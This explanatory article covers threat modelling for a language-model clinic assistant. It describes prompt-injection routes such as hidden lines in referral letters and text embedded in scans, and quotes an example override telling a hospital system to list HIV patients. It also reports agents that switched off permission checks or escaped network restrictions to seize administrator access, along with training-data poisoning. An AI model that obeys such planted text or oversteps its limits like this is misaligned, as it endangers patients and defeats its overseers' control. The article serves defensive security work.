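# Threat modelling for language-model applications that handle patient data: treating the model as an untrusted component

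## What does it mean to treat the model as an untrusted component?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, the text that should follow. It can summarise a hospital letter, draft a reply to a patient or suggest a diagnosis. Developers now connect these models to clinics' electronic records, patient messaging portals and appointment books. All of these hold patient data, meaning any health information that someone could link to a person. US law calls it protected health information.

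In security engineering, treating a component as untrusted means having another part of the system check its output before anything acts on it, because an attacker may have influenced that output. A bank's server treats a customer's web browser this way, checking every payment request because the person using the browser could have altered it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should treat language models the same way, enforcing security rules in the surrounding system instead of relying on the model to follow them.

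### One stream of tokens

The example here is an invented application, the clinic assistant, which reads portal messages, referral letters and records, drafts replies, and books appointments for a clinic with 40,000 patients. When a clinician opens a new referral and asks the assistant how urgent it is, the model must receive three texts: the developer's standing instructions, the clinician's question, and the referral letter, which somebody outside the clinic wrote.

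The application's code joins the developer's prompt and the outside data end to end. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this operation as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that describes the task, d is the outside data, and the double bar means joining two strings of text. Software then splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The word "cancel" gets the same embedding whether the developer wrote it or the author of a letter in the outside data did.

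Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, build a proof on that fact. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate for guessing which one produced a given internal representation is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap. Instructions and letters share a vocabulary, so their representations overlap, TV stays below 1 and some error always remains. From this and two further steps, Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention. However, the proof assumes overlap, rather than deriving it, for the deeper layers, where context could help to tell the sources apart. It also gives no estimate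 of how often a real model fails.

Model makers use special marker tokens to divide the text a model processes into roles, such as the developer's instructions, the user's turn and material fetched from outside, and they train the model to give each role a different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal representation of roles follows those markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the wording was identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. They then relabelled text that real users had typed as output from a tool. Across four models, the probes still gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text.

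So the wording mattered more than the label. A line in a referral letter that sounds like a clinician's order registers inside the model much as a clinician's order would. Ye and colleagues also found that the more strongly a planted command registered as user text, the more often the model followed it. They tested models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, but not the largest ones. Delimiters and written warnings around outside text are still worth having, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they "do not create a hard security boundary".

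### Prompt injection, retrieval and agents

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types the text into the model. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured hospital system to ignore its instructions and list every patient with an HIV diagnosis.

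Indirect injection hides instructions in content the model reads as part of its work. Goh and colleagues note that an attacker could plant them in imported clinical notes or documents from outside the hospital. The planted text need not be visible to a human reader. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that the recruiter's model approves it, and a referral letter could carry a hidden line just as easily. In these attacks the user is honest, and the attacker only needs to get a document in front of the model. Clinics routinely accept documents from strangers.

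The amount of damage that follows depends on what the model is connected to. Retrieval means fetching documents or records and placing them in the model's input for use in its answer. For example, the clinic assistant might retrieve a patient's last three blood results before drafting a reply about a warfarin dose. Retrieval also brings in text that nobody in the conversation has looked at. A tool call is a request, such as "book this patient on Tuesday at ten", that the model writes in a fixed format and ordinary program code carries out. An agent is a language model that can call tools and choose its next step from the results. In *Prompt injection attacks*, Armitage (2025), a GP writing for other GPs, describes an agent that works through incoming correspondence, arranges the investigations a letter calls for and schedules the follow-up appointment.

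If the model has no tools, a successful injection produces a bad paragraph for one reader, but if it has tools, the same injected sentence can affect the appointment book or outgoing messages. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker controlled those tools directly. Armitage cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. An attacker could have sent an email whose text made the assistant leak the recipient's information without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

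### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

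Nobody had broken in, and the code that wrote the output had been correct when it was written. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters": it had some authority from the operators and some from the user, but no way to state which it was using at a given moment. A list of forbidden file names would not have fixed that, because someone would have had to add every new sensitive file to it.

The clinic assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the clinic's authority to search records, which the author of a referral letter does not have. If a line in the letter leads the assistant to run a search and put the results in an outgoing message, the author has used the clinic's authority through the assistant.

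The parallel does not extend to the remedy. Hardy proposed the capability, an object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and one supplied by the user for the debugging output. This works because a compiler is ordinary code, and its programmer knows whose authority each line should use. A language model's tool calls have no such separation, because the model generates each one from everything in its context at once. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

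If outsiders can steer a model's output, programmers should treat that output with the same suspicion as user input. GTKlondike reached this conclusion in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, written in 2023 for AI Village, a community of security researchers. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. GTKlondike argued that the boundary between the model and the outside world runs in both directions, because input can attack the model and the model's output can attack the people and programs that receive it. Since models have no built-in concept of authorization, GTKlondike advised putting access controls on the data sources and treating a request from the model like one from any ordinary user. In the clinic, when the assistant requests a chart, the record system checks whether the logged-in clinician may open it,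 regardless of the reason the assistant gives.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language used to give commands to databases. Early websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a form straight into the text of a command, so a visitor who typed fragments of SQL could make the database run them. Parameterised queries ended this wherever developers used them. The developer writes a command with gaps in it and sends the values for the gaps separately, and the database never interprets a value as part of the command. If someone types an SQL command into the surname field, the database searches for a patient with that text as their surname.

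David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that the resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so values have no separate channel. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. Developers can still make attacks less likely and less harmful, but David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

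Model makers have hardly disputed this. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in sounding more optimistic. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a researcher from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, still called it an "unresolved problem".

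### Manipulation, error and overstepping

A model's actions need checking even when nobody is attacking the system, because models also make mistakes on their own. If two patients are called Margaret Hughes, the clinic assistant could book an appointment for the wrong one. GTKlondike declined to class invented answers as a vulnerability, arguing that they result from how next-token prediction works, and told designers to plan around them.

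A model may also overstep, exceeding its instructions without anyone prompting it to. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 occasionally did this to finish a user's task. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes one form of it, in which the model launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic put the rate below 0.01% of the completions it monitored. That is rare, but at a rate of exactly 0.01%, an assistant producing 1,000 completions a day would overstep about once every ten days.

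Christodorescu and colleagues describe a more serious case inside OpenAI, in which agents in training and evaluation, with some model-level safeguards disabled, used a shared software-package service to get around their network restrictions. The agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. External controls can fail too, as they did here when the agents escaped through a service that the designers had left open for another purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues take the incident as evidence that a control must cover every path, including indirect ones.

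Checking actions outside the model is useful because the check does not depend on why the model made a request. A record system that refuses any search beyond the current patient's chart will block such a search whether it results from a planted instruction, a model error or an agent exceeding its task. This check does not detect a wrong dose in a permitted reply.

Treating the model as untrusted does not imply that it is malicious, just as a ward that has a second nurse check each dose of morphine is not accusing the first nurse of theft.

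### Will better models make the checks unnecessary?

One objection to treating the model as untrusted is that its weakness is temporary. Models improve quickly, and a good enough one might not act on the planted sentence. External controls also take engineering time and get in the way of useful work. OpenAI wants people to trust its browser agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". To achieve this, it trains an attacking model by trial and error to find injections that work, then retrains the agent to resist them.

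Researchers are also trying to build in the missing separation between instructions and data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every token that arrives as data, so that the model represents "cancel" in a letter differently from "cancel" in an instruction. Averaged across several small models, this cut the success rate of injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one standard benchmark, and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. The models had no training against attacks, which makes the gain more impressive. But more than a third of attacks on the harder benchmark still succeeded, so the defence is far less reliable than a parameterised query.

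Robustness also does not rise reliably with each release. The review of Mythos 5.1 notes better resistance to indirect injection, but Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the preceding Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. That would fit Ye and colleagues' view that current defences mostly memorise known attacks and do not track where text came from.

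Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare building a model that is always helpful and harmless to building software that is always helpful and harmless. Hospitals do not assume that their other software meets this standard.

Evidence could still settle the matter. A probe like the one Ye and colleagues built could show whether a new model follows the label when the label and wording conflict, including for phrasings absent from its training. Attack tests would have to match the deployment, since the same model can block every attempt in one setting and fail often in another, as VentureBeat reported of Claude Opus 4.6. They would also have to allow many attempts, because portal messages cost nothing to send. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker who sends a thousand messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

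A guarantee would need a different architecture. Pant and colleagues list designs that their proof does not cover, including separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, and attention layers that structurally block untrusted text from the computation that decides on actions. ASIDE only partly separates the two kinds of text, because the rotated tokens still pass through the same attention layers as the instructions. Pant and colleagues also list an external policy engine that decides which tool calls go ahead, and a clinic can put one around the models it already has.

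A model proven immune to prompt injection could still confuse two patients named Margaret Hughes. To justify removing the checks, a developer would also need to show that, over months of clinical use, the model makes mistakes and oversteps its task unprompted rarely enough for a clinic to accept those failures without the checks.

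## How is a threat model for a health application drawn up?

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it and how, and which control addresses each route of attack. Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on the practice, organises the work around four questions: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job? Answering the first question for the clinic assistant requires a diagram, and anything missing from the diagram will probably be missing from the rest of the analysis.

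### Drawing the data flows

Security engineers usually draw a data flow diagram, in which arrows show data moving between people, programs and stores. In words, the clinic assistant's diagram looks like this:

1. A patient types a message into the portal, which stores it.
2. A referring practice sends a letter. Scanning software turns it into text and files it in the patient's record.
3. Hospitals and laboratories send discharge summaries and results, which enter the record automatically.
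4. Staff write notes in the record and put questions to the assistant.
5. The orchestrator, which is the ordinary program code around the model, gathers the question, the new message or letter and parts of the chart, and passes them all to the model.
6. Outside tools, such as a translation service, give the orchestrator a description of what they do and later return results. Both end up in the model's input.
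7. The model returns text, which is either a draft or a tool call.
8. The orchestrator shows drafts to staff, passes approved replies to the portal and sends bookings to the appointment book.
9. The orchestrator copies prompts and answers into a log, which therefore fills up with patient data.

In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi diagrammed a health assistant based on openCHA, an open-source design, and counted 33 data flows among five outside parties, seven running processes and four data stores.

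Nagaraja and Bahsi drew the model as a process because it takes an active part in planning. If they had drawn it as a data store, their method would not have covered impersonation of the model's legitimate callers or the model gaining excess privileges. They add that a model rented over the internet would count as an outside party, and the main threats listed against it would then be impersonation and missing accountability. Prompt injection would be listed only against the arrows leading to the model. A clinic that rents its model should still draw it as a process.

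### Marking the trust boundaries

The obvious trust boundary is between the clinic and everyone who sends it text. Another surrounds the model, since the orchestrator has to check its output. The record system and the appointment book each need their own boundary, so that they check the orchestrator's requests themselves instead of relying on its checks. The last boundary is where data goes out to patients and suppliers.

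Nagaraja and Bahsi marked eight trust boundaries. They assumed mutual trust between components inside the same boundary and concentrated on the data flows that cross one. This is normal practice, but it causes a problem with patient records. Their patient database sits inside a trusted zone. In a clinic, a referral letter crosses the outer boundary once, when it arrives, and then becomes part of the record. If the assistant retrieves the chart six weeks later, the letter comes from a trusted store, with any planted sentence still in it.

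The clinic should decide how far to trust a passage by who wrote it, not by where it is stored. The record system attaches the author and source to each document, and the orchestrator treats a stranger's letter as untrusted every time it reads it. Many systems will not have that information for older scanned documents, so those must be treated as untrusted too.

### What the clinic has to protect, and from whom

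The assets are the confidentiality and accuracy of 40,000 records, and staff's ability to reach them in time. The assets also include the appointment book, the assistant's login credentials and the log from flow 9, which is easy to forget.

Health records differ from most business data in three ways that affect how threats are scored. Outsiders routinely write into them. A falsified entry can injure someone. For example, if a planted line removes a penicillin allergy from a summary, a clinician may prescribe penicillin to that patient. Disclosure is also permanent, because nobody can replace a patient's psychiatric history the way a bank replaces a stolen card number.

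Emergency access conflicts with the other security requirements. A control that locks everything when it detects something odd is acceptable in an expense system but dangerous when a patient has collapsed in the waiting room. Staff therefore need a way to open the patient's chart without going through the assistant. The assistant should have no emergency override, because an attacker could trigger it by planting text that claims an emergency.

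The threat model lists everyone who can write text that the language model will read: patients, referring practices, staff, operators of upstream hospital and laboratory systems, tool suppliers, and anyone who can impersonate one of these. Most will never attack anything, but the threat model records what each could do if they were malicious or if someone had taken over their account.

### STRIDE for the system, PHANTOM-B for the model

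STRIDE is a threat checklist that engineers have used for more than 25 years. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst asks which of the six could happen at each element of the diagram. For the referral letter, somebody could forge a practice's letterhead or alter a letter on its way. The clinic might be unable to prove who sent it. An eavesdropper could read it, and somebody could send so many junk letters that the clinic misses the real one. The sender could also include an instruction that gets the assistant to search records the sender has no right to search.

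Nagaraja and Bahsi found prompt injection at two places in their diagram, on the flow from the user to the web application and inside the model process. Security engineers own the first and data scientists the second, and the paper warns that these teams often work separately. The paper's larger weakness is that it keeps invented answers out of scope by assuming the model's output is trustworthy, which a clinic cannot do.

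*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) fills much of this gap. The name is an acronym for eight threats that matter to anyone who calls a language model: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. It applies only to the model and the code that calls it, while STRIDE still covers the whole diagram. The list is meant to help an analyst find specific problems, and the analyst need not worry about which heading a problem belongs under.

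For the clinic assistant, several of them cover problems that STRIDE would probably miss. Hallucination requires the clinic to consider what happens when a summary includes a blood result that no laboratory reported. Over-reliance means accepting the model's work because checking it takes time, as a doctor with sixty drafts to approve before lunch might easily do. Non-explainability matters because the clinic has to be able to say why a referral was marked routine. Shostack points out that asking the model is not enough, because it will produce a plausible explanation whether or not that was the cause. The orchestrator should instead log which documents the model received.

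Threats can also enter earlier, during the model's training. Shostack cites research in which roughly 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. Goh and colleagues report that a tampered medical model can keep its normal benchmark scores, so a clinic's acceptance test may not detect the tampering.

PHANTOM-B leaves out defences because Shostack expects them to change faster than the threats. It also can't replace a carefully drawn diagram. Shostack describes a student on a training course who called a diagram made by a language model "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries.

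### An attack tree, worked to the end

Checklists produce long lists of separate threats. An attack tree connects them by starting from the attacker's goal and working backwards through the steps needed to reach it. Branches are joined by OR if any one of them is enough, and by AND if all of them are necessary.

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built attack trees for three goals: altering care, leaking records and blocking access to them. They worked out the first in full, rating each outcome from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact and multiplying the two. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scored 20, corrupted medication advice 16, unauthorised procedures 12, and one patient's details leaking into another's session 9. The leak scored lowest partly because they argued that staff can often reverse such a mix-up. Staff can correct the care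 plan but can't undo the disclosure, so a clinic should score the same event again under leaking records.

In a second paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, replaced the likelihood rating with a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard scale for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

E is exploitability, which measures how easy a step is for the attacker. AV depends on how close the attacker has to be, AC on how complicated the attack is, PR on what privileges it needs, and UI on whether someone else has to act, such as by clicking a link. Each takes its weight from a fixed table. A step that anyone can take over the internet, with no special conditions, no account and no action by anyone else, scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, which is the maximum.

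The branch they scored to the end is prompt injection that alters care. The attacker must first get control of what reaches the model, and then the injected text must work. The paper lists five ways of doing the first part:

- hijacking a staff member's computer (3.89)
- hijacking an account (2.84)
- being a malicious user (2.84)
- intercepting a web session (2.22)
- stealing an access key (2.07)

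The attacker will choose the easiest option, so this step scores 3.89. The injection also scores 3.89. Since both have to succeed, the path's score is the lower of the two, which is also 3.89.

The next step is to compare controls. Stronger logins, device checks and tighter permissions across all five entry points reduced the path's score to 1.62. Guardrails on the injection step alone, such as normalising text and restricting which tasks it can trigger, reduced it to 2.22. Combining both sets of controls with human approval still gave 1.62, because the entry points had become the limiting step.

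However, the clinic assistant has a sixth way in, by posted letter. The sender needs no account or stolen key, so this scores 3.89, and improving staff logins will not lower it. When the other five ways in are secured, the paper's rules give the path a score of 2.22 with the letter included, instead of 1.62 without it. Even 2.22 is too low, because the rules treat the injection as complicated whenever at least half of the ways in are complicated, and three of the six now are. Securing the other five does not make the attack harder for the person writing the letter, so that path should still score 3.89.

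Human approval did not change the path score in the original tree, but it lowers the score from 2.22 to 1.62 in the clinic's tree, because the injection step now limits the attacker. A clinic that copied the published result could have spent its money on login security and skipped human approval, which it needs according to its own diagram.

The shape of the tree is more useful than these figures, which are estimates rather than measurements. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi borrowed weights from similar flaws catalogued in other software, and they describe the scores as a tool for ranking and comparison. The ranking is also coarse, because many of their paths had about the same overall severity, 7.5 out of 10, before any controls.

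### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The attack tree for leaking records can be shortened to a check that takes about a minute. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, someone who controls the content may be able to make it send them the data. Removing any one blocks this route, just as removing one condition blocks an AND branch of the tree.

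The clinic assistant has all three, because it reads charts, reads strangers' letters, and drafts messages that are sent outside the clinic. Data can also leave in less obvious ways. The reason given for an appointment may appear in the patient's portal. If the screen that shows a draft to staff loads images automatically, an image address containing patient details would send those details to an outside server before anybody had approved the reply.

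Meta published a stricter version in October 2025 as the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them.

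An assistant that can cancel appointments but cannot send anything out would pass Willison's test, yet an instruction planted in its input could still make it cancel Tuesday's cardiology appointments. The Rule of Two covers this case because it also counts the power to change things. Willison objected, however, that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input combined with that power as safe if no private data was involved. A booking agent with no access to charts could still be made to fill every slot for a month.

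The clinic has to read letters, and the assistant would be of little use without access to charts, so the third property is the one to restrict. The assistant still drafts replies, but a member of staff sends them. Bookings go through a policy check, which is ordinary program code outside the model that allows or blocks each requested action. It would permit an appointment only for the patient whose letter is open, and only in a free slot.

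Both tests miss an injection that only changes the answer the model was asked to give, because this attack needs no extra access. For example, an assistant that only summarises referrals for a clinician passes both tests because it cannot send data out or change anything. A hidden line in a referral letter could still make it describe a suspected cancer as routine.

### Checking the result against the OWASP lists

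OWASP publishes two top-ten lists that can serve as a cross-check once the diagram is drawn. The numbering changes between editions. In the list for language-model applications, "LLM06" was sensitive information disclosure in the 2023–24 edition and excessive agency in the 2025 edition, and it is now unbounded consumption. A number cited without a year in a supplier's compliance sheet could refer to any of the three.

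The current OWASP list for language-model applications dates from August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, gives it in rank order. OWASP published its list for agents in December 2025, labelled it for 2026, and was still offering that edition in late November 2026. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of its leaders, explains the entries in the agent list. The two columns below are separate lists, so entries in the same row need not be related.

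| No. | Language-model applications (LLM01:2026 to LLM10:2026) | Agentic applications (ASI01 to ASI10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
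| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Excessive agency means giving the model more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs. Unbounded consumption is uncontrolled use that runs up costs or makes the service unavailable. Hidden context is whatever the developer puts in the model's input but does not intend users to see. Vectors and embeddings are the lists of numbers that retrieval systems use to find related documents. If one supplier hosts several clinics on the same index, a user at one clinic may be able to infer what another clinic's documents contain.

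The 2026 language-model list is the first that OWASP compared with a large record of incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the record held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Practitioners still voted it first. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. This may well be right, but the counts can't confirm it, and vulnerability databases are also unlikely to record a clinic's assistant misreading a letter. Misinformation ranked far higher in the incidents than in the vote, which is a reason for clinics to give ordinary wrong answers as much attention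 as attacks.

Two entries led the clinic to change its plan. In the first, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will discover hidden context and to keep passwords and access keys out of it. Goh and colleagues cite a multi-turn attack that raised the average success rate across ten models from 17.7% to 86.2%. The second entry, on human-agent trust, is more awkward because the plan relies heavily on staff approval. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an assistant that declares a supplier's payment safe because of a poisoned memory entry, and a finance worker then approves the payment. The approval screen should therefore show the original letter beside the draft, and not the model's account of what it has checked.

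### The clinic assistant's threat table

Each row lists a route into the system, a control on that route that does not depend on the model behaving correctly, and the remaining risk.

| Who writes, and where | What could go wrong | Control outside the model | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, in a portal message | The text steers the assistant into another patient's chart | The record system returns only the chart of the patient who wrote | The reply misstates the patient's own record |
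| Referring practice, or someone posing as one, in a letter | A planted line changes the urgency or a drug in the summary | Sender checked against known practices; clinician reads the original before deciding | A real practice's account is hijacked; a busy reader trusts the summary |
| Hospital or laboratory system, in an automatic import | Planted text waits in the chart and takes effect weeks later | Every document keeps its author and source; tool calls limited whenever outside text is present | The text still influences the wording of answers |
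| Staff, in notes and questions | An employee looks up a neighbour, or pastes in text with a hidden instruction | The assistant has only the logged-in person's access rights; the record system logs each lookup | Misuse within those rights comes to light only afterwards |
| Tool supplier, in tool descriptions and results | An altered description redirects the assistant, or patient data goes to the supplier | Fixed list of tools and versions; the orchestrator sends only the fields a tool needs | A compromised supplier sees those fields |
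| Model supplier, through training or an update | The model contains a hidden behaviour | Fixed model version; retesting before each update | Tests miss the trigger |
| Any of the above, through a draft on screen | A link or image carries data out before approval | Drafts shown as plain text with outside addresses blocked | Staff approve a harmful reply |
| Anyone, by sending large volumes | The assistant slows down or stops | Limits per sender; staff can open charts and book without it | Slower service, including for honest patients |
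| Nobody (the model errs or oversteps) | The wrong Margaret Hughes gets the appointment | Booking code matches date of birth and record number to the open chart | The right patient gets wrong advice |

For each entry in the last column, a named person at the clinic has to accept the risk or pay for another control. In several entries, the risk is that a permitted reply contains wrong content, which no access control catches. The clinic also has to update the table when the system changes. If it later lets the assistant send routine replies without approval, the human check in the row about drafts no longer covers those replies, and the assistant fails the Rule of Two.

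### Does threat modelling reduce breaches?

The published work on these methods does not show whether they make applications more secure. Nagaraja and Bahsi left it to future work to have clinicians and security practitioners check their risk scores, and their before-and-after figures come from modelling a system without attacking it. Shostack suggests trying PHANTOM-B but reports no trial of it. OWASP used its incidents to rank risks, but did not compare organisations that followed its list with organisations that did not.

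A comparison of clinics that do and don't use threat modelling would be hard to interpret, because those that use it probably also take other precautions, such as patching their servers. A smaller experiment would be feasible, in which several teams review the same design with known flaws planted in it, half of them use the method, and the researchers count the flaws each team finds. The case for threat modelling currently rests on reasoning and on its low cost compared with discovering the image-loading exit after data has left through it.

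Most US clinics are legally required to do some version of this work. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to health plans, most providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It requires an "accurate and thorough assessment" of risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data. These correspond closely to the attack-tree goals of leaking records, altering care and blocking access. The rule does not prescribe a method, so a diagram and a threat table can form part of the assessment. However, the assessment must cover all the electronic patient data the clinic holds, not only the data the assistant handles. A separate provision requires a procedure for obtaining necessary patient data in an emergency.

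In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services published a proposal to make these duties much more specific. Clinics would have to keep a written inventory of their technology and a map of how patient data moves through it, and update both at least once a year. In the explanation published with the proposal, the department says it expects a risk analysis of AI tools to consider how much patient data a tool can reach and who receives its output. The federal regulatory agenda gave May 2026 as the target for a final rule, but that date is not binding. The existing text applies until a final rule takes effect, so a clinic should check the Federal Register for one before settling the form of its analysis. The nine flows listed for the clinic assistant would be a start on the map whether or not the rule changes.

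## How easily can current models be manipulated?

In medical tests on models released up to 2025, attackers usually changed the model's answer in between a third and almost all of their attempts, depending on the model and the attack. The newest models resist much better in general tests. In one, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 2% of the time. But the medical tests measured bad advice, while the newer, general tests mostly measure harmful actions, such as sending out private data, so the results aren't directly comparable.

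### Tampering with a patient's question

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested whether injected text could make a chatbot recommend unsafe treatment. They wrote 12 scenarios, each a six-turn conversation between a simulated patient and a model, and tested three lightweight models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each scenario on each model three times with an injection and three times without, giving 108 injected and 108 control dialogues. In the injected dialogues, the researchers' code added instructions to the patient's message at turn three, when the patient asked for a treatment. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at turn four.

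The injected text used the patient's own details to make red ginseng for diabetes or oxycodone for a cough sound reasonable. For more dangerous advice, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, it cited fabricated meta-analyses or guidelines and attributed them to reputable sources.

The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%), while only 4 of 108 control dialogues produced the unsafe recommendation. It succeeded every time against the OpenAI and Google models and in 30 of 36 attempts against Claude 3 Haiku, which refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. The patient asked about safety at turn five, which might have prompted a correction, but the manipulated advice persisted at turn six in 75 of the 108 dialogues.

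The overall success rate combines very different harms. In 45 of the 108 injected dialogues, the attacker tried to make the model recommend red ginseng, and all 45 attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded less often for opioids (33 of 36) and for the two scenarios with drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy (15 of 18), but these rates are still high.

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues ran the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three flagship models. The attack succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while none of the control runs produced the recommendation. The results show that flagship models could fail in this way, but five runs per model are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%.

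Both experiments assumed that the attacker could change the patient's message before it reached the model. In the flagship test, code running in the patient's browser added hidden instructions to the first message. This limits how far the results apply to a clinic. An attacker who controls the browser could probably rewrite the answer on the patient's screen without manipulating the model. The injected text also reached the model as part of the user's message, whereas a line in a referral letter arrives as outside material, which developers train models to give less authority. The 94.4% figure therefore probably overstates the risk from a letter, but it is hard to say by how much, because Ye and colleagues found that models often respond to how a passage sounds rather than to its label.

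The fabricated evidence is more worrying for the clinic assistant. A letter that quotes an invented guideline can mislead a model without containing any command, because a model summarising the letter has no independent way to check whether the guideline exists.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests an even stronger attacker, who can write the model's instructions. On notes from real patients, malicious instructions cut the share of cases in which GPT-4o recommended a vaccine from 88% to 6%, and raised recommendations of dangerous drug combinations from 1% to 61%. Newer models were no safer, and Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama 2 models. PMC-Llama 13B, a specialist medical model, changed its advice much less, but only because it was bad at following instructions in general, so a comparison based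 on attack success alone could make it look secure.

### Instructions hidden in scans

Hospitals often receive images from outside, sometimes on a disc that the patient carries in. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such an image contains text addressed to the model. They took 18 images of confirmed, easily visible cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of melanomas. They added text telling the model to describe the organ as healthy, either in the image itself, in the preceding image or in the accompanying prompt. They made 594 attacks across four models.

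| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

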